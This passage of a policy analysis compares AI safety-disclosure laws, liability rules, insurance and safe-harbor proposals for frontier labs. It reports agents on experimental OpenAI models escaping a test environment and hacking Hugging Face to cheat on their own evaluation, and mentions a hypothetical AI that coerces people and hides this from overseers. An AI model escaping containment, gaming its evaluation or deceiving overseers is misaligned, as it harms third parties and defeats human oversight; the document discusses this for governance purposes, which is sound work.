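| Threshold for the main duties | 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in revenue | Same as California | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the AI Office |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
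| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | The state attorney general | The state attorney general; a new state office handles missing filings | The European Commission, through its AI Office |

The EU began enforcing the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models on schedule, although in 2026 it postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

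### How a published promise can bind

S.B. 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and a breach can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, though the law doesn't define how safe a model must be. Suppose Halden promises in its framework that two outside teams will test every model for hacking ability before release. If Halden releases a model after only one team has tested it, the state can seek a penalty without proving that the model was dangerous, whereas no one could bring a negligence claim until someone was hurt.

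The state also needs to find out that the second team never did its tests, and Halden's employees are the people most likely to know. S.B. 53 forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give those staff an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates on the investigation. These protections cover only employees responsible for critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices the missing tests may not qualify. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York removed whistleblower protections from its Act altogether.

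A large lab may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This makes it riskier to publish an impressive framework and then ignore it. A lab can still redact trade secrets or security information from what it publishes, but it has to describe what it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Publication also helps outsiders compare labs. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. A large developer that says nothing about its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model now risks a penalty in California.

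### The lab can rewrite the promise

As with the Illinois audits, the lab decides what to promise and can promise little. It can also lower its standards later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Halden could drop its promise of a second outside test on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the change at the end of the month. Until then, customers would still see the old promise.

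Labs have weakened their policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, adding that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards, arguing that stopping alone would not help if its competitors carried on. Anthropic had by then published a separate framework for complying with S.B. 53, so California might not have been able to enforce the dropped pledge. A lab can therefore make its boldest promises in a voluntary document and more cautious ones in the document the law requires.

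These revisions don't prove that either lab became less safe overall. A framework written in 2023 may contain tests that no longer measure anything useful, and a law that prevented labs from changing their promises would encourage them to promise very little. But a disclosure law lets the lab decide whether a revision is justified, and the public can object but can't block it.

The lab also has much influence over what its promise means. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated S.B. 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as highly capable at hacking. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to keep such a model from acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI denied any breach, saying those safeguards were needed only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, but it conceded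 that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A court might read the framework differently, but only the attorney general, not a watchdog group, can sue for the penalty.

New York may eventually limit this choice. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would require the state to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. If it passed, a lab could no longer comply by publishing a weak policy and following it.

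### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the agents broke into the company's systems to cheat on their own evaluation. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

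This looks like exactly the kind of event a safety-reporting law should cover. Yet the state said that it did not meet S.B. 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and this causes death or injury
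- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A break-in that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion can only fall under the last of these, and a lab could dispute both the deception and the increase in risk. According to the Assembly's analysis, late changes to the bill narrowed some categories of the definition to incidents that actually cause harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

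New York's shorter, 72-hour deadline would not have helped, because the RAISE Act uses the same four categories of reportable incident. The definition in the June draft of a federal AI law might have worked better because, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, it did not require actual harm. After the attack, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen S.B. 53.

In Europe, the Code gives labs five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the AI Office could not fine them until 2 August. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

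### Enforcement so far

California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, but the front of its complaint names the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not S.B. 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it kept strict control over its experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI told officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give them details (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

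The case suggests that a lab's public statements can bind it even without a disclosure law, because older laws forbid companies from deceiving people. But a lab that has never described its safeguards is harder to accuse of lying about them. S.B. 53 adds to the older laws by requiring labs to produce statements that officials can check.

The attorney general is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents against each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000; if it counted a million misled users, it would be $5 billion. OpenAI may therefore face a larger penalty under the old law than under the one written for frontier AI. The state also wants a court order to change the company's practices, which could matter more than the money.

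California does not appear to have announced any penalty under S.B. 53 itself by early December 2026. That is weak evidence about whether labs are complying, because the law is less than a year old and incident reports are confidential. From 2027 the state will publish yearly summaries of these reports without naming the labs.

The EU can find out more without a lab's cooperation. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to fix it or withdraw it from the market. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked developers of the riskiest models additional questions. Stan reported in July that the unit responsible for this work had 36 people. A unit that size can probably investigate a few labs properly, but it would struggle to check every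 framework and every new model.

### Does being compared make labs more open?

Researchers were grading AI companies' openness before California required any disclosure. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose on topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use their models. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

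Part of the fall may come from changes to the test, since the researchers added harder questions and companies they had not graded before. Even so, two years of public scores had not pushed every company toward openness. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored in the middle. The researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but see little reward for a high one. If they are right, public scores mostly discourage a lab from being the worst.

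The index came out in December 2025, just before S.B. 53 took effect, so it provides a baseline for measuring the law's effects. The law is unlikely to raise scores much, because it doesn't cover much of what the index measures, such as disclosure of training data sources, and a lab could comply fully and still score poorly.

### What a reporting duty costs small companies

The best evidence on whether reporting rules protect large firms comes from accounting. After the fraud at Enron, Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American public companies to report on their internal financial controls and have an auditor check them. Companies whose publicly traded shares were worth at least $75 million had to comply from late 2004, while smaller ones got several more years.

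Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies just above and just below the threshold at which the rule applied. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so the differences between them roughly show the rule's effects. Section 404 approximately doubled audit fees for companies near the threshold and made their earnings reports more conservative, which was one of its aims. But on balance it lowered the market value of small firms, so investors apparently thought it cost these firms more than it was worth.

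Some companies avoided the rule by keeping the value of their publicly traded shares under $75 million. A company can do this by buying back shares or by not issuing new ones, which may mean giving up an investment. To keep this from distorting his results, Iliev sorted companies by their share values in 2002, before they had much reason to manipulate them.

AI disclosure laws should cause much less of this. Section 404 required an audit, whereas S.B. 53 lets a lab write its own documents and include them in the technical reports that leading labs already publish. S.B. 53's threshold is also far higher, and few companies with nearly $500 million in sales would turn down customers to avoid writing these documents.

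California's law constrains smaller developers of frontier models even less. They must provide the basic reports, but the law's penalty clause (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, Public.Law) applies only to large developers, as does New York's.

The EU's rules could be harder on small companies. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 million in annual sales could be fined three quarters of its revenue. Officials would be unlikely to go that far, but the company's investors might still want legal advice about the risk.

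### How much do the fines matter?

New York's maximum fines match those in Illinois, and California's are no higher. California can fine a lab up to $1 million per violation, which a lab with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of yearly revenue would cost that lab $1.5 billion, or 11 days of sales. California would have to prove 1,500 violations to collect as much.

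Suppose Halden has grown to that size, and its framework requires two more weeks of testing before it can release a model that should earn $5 billion a year. Waiting would cost about $190 million in sales. If Halden cared only about the fine, it would break its promise and pay California $1 million. It might still wait for fear of losing customers or being sued for deception, or because of EU rules if it sells there.

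S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act constrain a leading lab only weakly. They make it harder for the lab to abandon a safety practice quietly, but they don't stop it from doing so openly. The EU's rules constrain a lab considerably more, mainly because officials can investigate models, order changes and impose large fines.

Disclosure duties give the leading labs little protection from competitors in all three cases, and the least in the two American states. They may help new competitors a little, since a start-up can read the leaders' published frameworks and copy their methods without paying to develop them. The EU's lower thresholds cover more of the leaders' potential rivals, so its rules protect the leaders somewhat more, though much less than a licence that a newcomer might fail to get.

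## Does liability fall hardest on the largest developers?

Uncapped liability usually constrains a rich lab more than a poor one, because a court can't collect more than a company has. A lab with $100 billion in assets would have to pay all of a $10 billion judgment, while a start-up with $1 billion could lose at most $1 billion. But compulsory insurance, legal bills and the loss of suppliers can make liability harder on small companies than on large ones.

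### What a victim has to prove

Suppose criminals trick Halden's model into helping them shut down a city's power grid. A man who depends on a ventilator at home dies, and his family sues Halden. If negligence is the standard, the family has to prove that:

- Halden owed him a duty of care
- Halden took less than reasonable care
- this carelessness caused his death, and Halden could have foreseen harm of that kind
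- the law awards damages for the loss

The second point would be hard to prove. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that under current law developers are liable only if they skip a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. If Halden did the usual safety training and testing, the family would probably lose, even if Halden's engineers knew that a determined attacker could get past the safeguards. Courts also rarely ask whether the activity was worth its risks. Weil points out that when a driver hits someone with an SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether anyone needed such a large car. The family could therefore argue that Halden tested its model badly, but would struggle to argue that Halden should never have released it.

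Strict liability already applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping a tiger or blasting rock with dynamite. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI the same way. Product liability is a weaker version that makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. The family would have to show a defect, and many courts call a design defective only if the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one. That would bring back much of the argument over whether the developer took reasonable care.

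Halden could also dispute causation under any of these rules. If the criminals could have got the same help from a free model, Halden will argue that the power would have failed anyway.

### American law in late 2026

Most of the prominent cases against AI developers concern psychological harm to users. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted thirteen more complaints in one week of October, eight of them from state attorneys general.

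Courts have not settled whether software is a product. Product liability traditionally covers tangible goods rather than services, and SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes courts as undecided about extending it to social media features. Plaintiffs can avoid the question by alleging negligence. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an early chatbot case, a federal judge let product liability claims go forward in 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

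AI companies may also claim immunity under Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, plaintiffs reply that a chatbot's human-like manner and persistent memory are the company's own design choices. A plaintiff who wins that argument still has to meet the ordinary requirements of product liability.

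The case closest to the power-grid example concerns the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, saying it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, much the same defense Halden would make about the criminals in its case.

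That defence is weaker if a lab's own records describe the danger. In April 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to halt a wrongful death suit against OpenAI, noting that claims about missing warnings depend on which risks the defendant knew about (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*).

Congress could settle some of these questions with the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would define AI systems as products and let victims, states and the federal government sue developers under federal law. A plaintiff could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. States could keep stronger protections. The bill as introduced has no revenue threshold, so it would apply to a start-up as well as to Google.

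Weil worked on strict liability bills in New York and Rhode Island. The Rhode Island bill, introduced in 2025, applies when a model injures someone other than its user by doing something that would be wrongful if a person did it, and the user neither intended the harm nor could reasonably have expected it. The bill would not help the dead man's family, because the criminals intended the blackout. The family would have a much stronger claim if an AI agent had switched off the grid on its own while carrying out an innocent task.

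### Companies too poor to pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care. They also take up dangerous activities that they would avoid if they had to pay in full. Someone with $30,000, for example, treats a $100,000 accident as if it cost $30,000.

Suppose a $50 million precaution would cut the chance that a model causes a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.2%. The precaution is worth the money because it prevents $80 million in expected harm. Under strict liability, a lab with $100 billion in assets would have to pay for the whole accident, so it takes the precaution. A company with $1 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it only $8 million in expected liability, and it doesn't take it. The company would need at least $6.25 billion in assets for the precaution to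 pay for itself.

The table shows what each company should expect to pay for the precaution, damages and insurance together. It assumes that insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out, and that the law lets the richer lab insure itself.

| Rule | Lab with $100 billion | Company with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $50 million, with the precaution | $10 million, without it |
| Strict liability | $70 million, with the precaution | $10 million, without it |
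| Strict liability with compulsory insurance, when insurers can check precautions | $70 million, with the precaution | $70 million, with the precaution |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance, when insurers can't check | $70 million, with the precaution | $100 million, without it |

Under plain strict liability, the smaller company pays $60 million less than the leader for a model that is five times as likely to cause the accident. Its model creates $100 million in expected harm, but the company pays for only $10 million and its victims bear the rest. A leading lab therefore has little reason to want uncapped liability as protection from competitors, since the rule favors those with less to lose.

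Negligence reduces the problem somewhat, as Shavell found, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. In this example, it lowers the break-even point from $6.25 billion in assets to $5 billion. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when precautions cost money, as AI safeguards do. Here, though, the $50 million cost of safeguards is too small a share of the assets of a company near the break-even point to change the result.

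A start-up's owners may have more at stake than its assets suggest. If investors value the company at $8 billion, bankruptcy could cost them all of it, and the precaution would save them an expected $64 million. They would want the company to take it, even though victims might be able to collect little more than $1 billion. A rich lab, by contrast, can limit its liability by putting a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets. One remedy Shavell discusses is to make the parent company liable too.

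### Compulsory insurance

Legislators could make the smaller company more careful by requiring it to insure against the full $10 billion. If the insurer can check the company's precautions, the company will spend $50 million on them to reduce its premium from $100 million to $20 million. Its total cost is then $70 million, the same as the leader's, but that is 7% of its assets and 0.07% of the leader's.

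Some companies could not afford this. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can shut out companies that ought to be allowed to operate but have few assets. A minimum-asset rule is cruder, because it would exclude a company that could easily pay a fair premium but doesn't own $10 billion.

The public doesn't necessarily lose when a fair premium drives a company out of the market, since the company had been relying on its victims to bear most of the risk. But insurers have little experience of AI disasters and may add a large margin for uncertainty, which a leading developer avoids if it insures itself.

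If insurers can't tell careful developers from careless ones, the smaller company pays $100 million whatever it does, so it has no reason to take the precaution. The leader then has both the safer model and a $30 million cost advantage. Auditing small developers could help them by giving insurers a reason to charge the careful ones less.

### Legal bills and suppliers who leave

DuPont's experience with jaw implants shows how expensive lawsuits can be even for a company that wins them. It supplied a polymer to Vitek, the leading American maker of these implants, which went bankrupt in 1990 after surgeons found widespread problems with them. Patients then sued DuPont. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that the company faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation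 took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Each implant had contained about five cents' worth of its polymer, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the business.

A start-up with $20 million in sales might not survive the legal costs of many lawsuits, even if it won them. Plaintiffs have less reason to sue a company that can't pay, so the leading labs will probably attract more suits. Tech Justice Law lists Google as a defendant in *Garcia* alongside the much smaller Character Technologies. But the leading labs can spread their legal costs over far more customers. If they win favorable precedents, competitors can use them without paying for the litigation.

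Large companies can also respond to lawsuits by refusing to supply small ones. In a January 1993 letter that Galasso and Luo reproduce, DuPont told implant makers that the costs of doing business with them had become unpredictable and excessive. It stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and other big suppliers withdrew too. In one survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

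Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by comparing patent applications for implants with those for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. Their data covered 46,645 patents in 2,696 narrow categories. They excluded jaw and breast implants, the two products at the center of the lawsuits, to isolate the effect of the supply problem on other implants. After 1990, the implant categories each averaged about 0.56 fewer patents a year than the comparison predicted, a fall of 36%.

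Demand for implants might have fallen anyway because the failures frightened patients. Galasso and Luo therefore also compared foreign companies that sold in the same American market but had easier access to foreign suppliers. Their implant patenting held up better. Patenting of the polymers themselves did not fall, which makes sense because the suppliers earned nearly all their money elsewhere. Implant patenting fell for companies of every size, but it fell less for the six largest patent holders, perhaps because they could offer suppliers better insurance and contracts.

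In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they did not subtract the cost of any injuries those devices would have caused.

An AI lab could be in DuPont's position when a start-up builds a medical product on its model. If Halden earns $200,000 a year from the start-up and expects $2 million in legal costs, it will probably cut the start-up off or require it to cover any claims. A lab that sells its own medical product would still have its own model, so a rule that at first burdened the big suppliers could end up protecting them in the markets their customers serve. The effect should be weaker in AI than in implants. AI labs get much of their revenue from business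 customers, whereas suppliers earned almost nothing from implant polymers. A start-up that loses its supplier may also be able to download another model.

These results don't show that liability generally discourages innovation. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier large studies, one of them their own, that found more research or patenting on average where liability was higher. This may be because companies were inventing safer products. Their later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), found that lawsuits over a type of device led both defendants and competitors to launch fewer new products of that type, but did not slow the companies' patenting.

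### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that negligence gives labs no reason to go beyond established practice, which may not be good enough for a technology that nobody knows how to make reliably safe. In the earlier example, a lab that takes the $50 million precaution still creates $20 million in expected harm. The lab can ignore that harm under negligence, but under strict liability it would be willing to spend up to $20 million on research to eliminate it. Weil adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide how careful a frontier lab ought to be.

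Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung saw liability as a supplement to regulation and worried that strict liability might hinder innovation. Weil replied that it would do so only when expected harm exceeded expected benefits. That holds if the lab and its customers can share the benefits through the price. Suppose a model would earn its developer $1 billion and give the public another $5 billion in benefits that the developer can't charge for, while creating $2 billion in expected harm. The public would be better off with the model, but a strictly liable developer would lose $1 billion by releasing it. Weil proposes subsidising such benefits directly, which would work if the government could identify them.

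### Charging for near misses

Even a lab with $100 billion could not pay for the worst accidents. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion in damage, the lab could lose only a tenth of that, so it has no financial reason to care about the rest. If the catastrophe destroyed the courts or killed everyone, no one could collect damages.

Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that tricks and coerces people into joining a drug trial, then conceals this from its human overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury decides that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages, so that the company also paid for the risk of catastrophe.

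Current law makes such an award unlikely. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to let them greatly exceed the ordinary damages. Here they would be 200 times as large. Weil thinks that state courts could relax the requirement of malice or recklessness and that legislators could change the rules in advance. The jury would also have to estimate the 0.2%, and an estimate of 0.02% would cut the award to $200 million. Weil points out that a regulator has to make similar estimates before anything has gone wrong, when there is less evidence.

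Near-miss damages would also fall hardest on rich labs, because a company with $1 billion couldn't pay a $2 billion award. Weil would address this by requiring developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that found neither an affordable insurer nor investors willing to put up the money instead could not deploy its model. The insurer would then have much the same power as a licensing agency. Weil accepts that this makes his plan a hybrid of liability and advance regulation.

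### Harm that lawsuits can't reach

The proposal depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. With $10 billion of available insurance, that limit is $10 trillion. If there are only ten near misses for every catastrophe, it falls to $100 billion. If near misses turned out to be rare, Weil says, governments might have to consider approval rules like the FDA's.

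A lab might also train a model to avoid near misses, the small failures that lead to lawsuits, while leaving it just as likely to cause a catastrophe. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agreed that this could happen. He would base damages on how closely the harm is related to the catastrophic risk, so that a lab gains little by preventing unrelated failures.

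Some harms have too many causes for a court to trace. If one lab publishes a powerful model and a competitor responds by rushing out an unsafe one, Weil thinks it would be implausible to hold the first lab liable for the resulting accident. Victims may also not discover that a model was involved. Liability could fall more heavily on the companies that keep the best records, because a lab that runs its model on its own servers may have records that a court can demand, while the developer of a downloaded model may have none. Foreign developers with no American assets could ignore a judgment, which would put American labs at a further disadvantage.

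*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and advance rules: who knows more about the danger, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run. The first and last favor liability for frontier AI, because labs know more about their models than officials do and courts need to act only after an accident. The other two favor regulation, because a lab might cause more harm than it can pay for, or harm that can't be traced to it. A second paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

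A regulator that knew about the $50 million precaution could require it. The company with $1 billion would then have to spend the $50 million, which liability alone would not have made it do, and its model would be as safe as the leader's. The leader would spend nothing extra, because it had already taken the precaution for fear of being sued.

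## What happens when certified compliance protects a lab from lawsuits?

A safe harbor protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. If the company shows the court after an accident that it met them, the victim's claim fails even if a jury would have found the company careless. Legislators in California, Illinois and Congress have considered offering AI developers this kind of protection. The effect of a safe harbor depends mainly on what the lab must do to qualify, who checks that it did, and which misconduct it is still liable for.

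### The terms of the bargain

In the earlier example, a $50 million precaution cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.2%, and a rich lab took it to avoid paying for the accident. Now suppose the lab can buy a $10 million certificate that blocks all claims. If the certifier requires the precaution, the lab spends $60 million and the expected harm stays at $20 million. The lab may think the extra $10 million worthwhile, because a jury could wrongly find it careless and even a successful defence is expensive. If the certifier doesn't require the precaution, the lab can skip it and spend only $10 million, which is $40 million less than under negligence law. The expected harm then rises to $100 million.

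A lab that certifies its own compliance will rarely fail, and one that pays a private auditor may get a lenient report, as Gujarat's factories did. Labs would find it harder to choose a lenient certifier if the government did the certifying, but a government certifier would need the expertise that licensing agencies lack.

The last term is the kind of fault that ends the protection. Suppose a terrorist makes a nerve agent with help from Halden's model. Halden was negligent if it skipped a test that a careful lab would have run. It was grossly negligent if it fell far short of ordinary care, for example by never testing for chemical weapons. It was reckless if its managers knew the model gave usable instructions and released it anyway. Intent would mean Halden wanted the attack, which is rarely true of a company.

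Victims have a realistic case against a lab that didn't test if gross negligence is enough to end the protection. If the law requires recklessness, they have to prove what the managers knew, which is harder when the lab never ran the test and so has no report showing the danger. A safe harbor that only recklessness ends can therefore give labs a reason not to test, unless testing is a condition of the protection.

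### Private regulators with a public licence

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They first published the idea in 2019. Under their plan, the government sets outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the private regulators work out how to achieve them. Companies can switch regulators, so the regulators compete on cost. A regulator that misses the government's targets can lose its licence, which is meant to stop regulators from competing on leniency.

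Under the plan in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026), a company in good standing with its regulator would also be in good standing with the government. This would protect the company from official penalties, but not necessarily from lawsuits by its victims. The plan would compel companies to take part.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer that joined one would be audited every year and, in return, would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. It would lose the immunity if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew the developer's certificate.

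The immunity would not cover harm from the lab's own use of a model. If a model escaped during testing and defrauded people, the victims could still sue. Ball's plan would therefore not have protected OpenAI from lawsuits over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's experimental models carried out. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which promotes independent verification organizations. OpenAI hired him in June 2026 as its head of strategic futures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. The idea's best-known advocate now works for a company that could benefit from it. He wrote the plan more than a year before OpenAI hired him, so the job is not evidence that he wrote it for the company.

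California's S.B. 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, came from the same circle. According to the California State Senate's *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California’s AI rules*, the bill would set up voluntary review panels to test AI programs, and Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman hoped other states would copy it, creating a policy "that can be national, even if it’s not federal". An early version would have let a developer use its certificate as a defence against claims for injury and property damage.

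The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers that publish technical documentation about their models, without involving a certifier. It concerns AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Developers would stay liable for recklessness and willful misconduct. The professional remains responsible for the advice, so an injured patient would still have someone to sue, unlike most people harmed by a terrorist.

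### The Illinois bill

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), known as S.B. 3444, offered labs more protection for less. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed it in February 2026. It covered "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm also had to come about in one of two ways:

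- someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model, with no meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it

The developer of a frontier model would not be liable for a critical harm unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To get this protection, it had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on its risk assessments when it released the model. A model counted as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than $100 million of computing, to train it.

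Press accounts tended to leave out the duty to follow the protocol, which made the bill look weaker than it was, but the conditions were still easy to meet. The protocol needed only a high-level summary of seven subjects. One was "whether and how" the developer uses outside assessors, so a lab that used none could say so. Halden had to follow the protocol only until release, so it could promise to watch for misuse afterward, then stop, and keep its immunity. It could also release an update without new documents if it didn't reasonably foresee a material difference in the model's abilities or dangers.

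A developer that complied with another state's "substantially similar" framework would also count as compliant. A court would probably have accepted California's S.B. 53 as similar, so the leading labs might have gained immunity in Illinois without doing anything new.

The protection also applied only to the most harmful incidents. Suppose Halden carelessly releases a model that acts on its own and kills 99 people. Their families can sue for negligence, and at $10 million per death Halden owes $990 million. If the model kills 100 people, the families have to prove recklessness, and Halden may owe nothing. Ball suggests a variant that would give full immunity only for smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage, and weaker protection or none for larger ones.

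| | Regulatory markets | Ball's plan | Illinois S.B. 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must labs take part? | Yes | No | No |
| What the lab has to do | Meet the requirements of the regulator it hires | Meet the standards of the private body it joins | Publish a protocol and a report, and follow the protocol until release |
| Who checks | A licensed private regulator | A licensed private body, every year | Nobody, unless a victim sues |
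| What the lab gets | Good standing with the government | Immunity from claims over misuse by others | Immunity from claims over the largest disasters |
| What it can still be sued for | Whatever the ordinary law covers | Gross negligence, recklessness, deceit, and harm from its own use of models | Recklessness and intent, and any smaller harm |

### OpenAI's support and retreat

OpenAI backed S.B. 3444 in April 2026. A spokesperson said, "We support approaches like this", and Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's Global Affairs team testified for the bill, warning against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

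Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). He exaggerated, since labs would still have been liable for recklessness and for smaller harms. Anthropic supported a rival bill that required safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for serious harm to children.

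Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that courts don't usually consider a company's state of mind when a highly dangerous activity causes harm. She thought the bill set the bar "very low", because intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible". He thought labs would get nearly complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

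Within days, in mid-April, Cunningham told Politico that the final version of the bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief for developers, according to PPC Land (2026). The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that backed the rival bill, said 90% of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As the group described it, the poll question didn't mention any conditions, so the result probably overstates opposition to a safe harbor with strict conditions.

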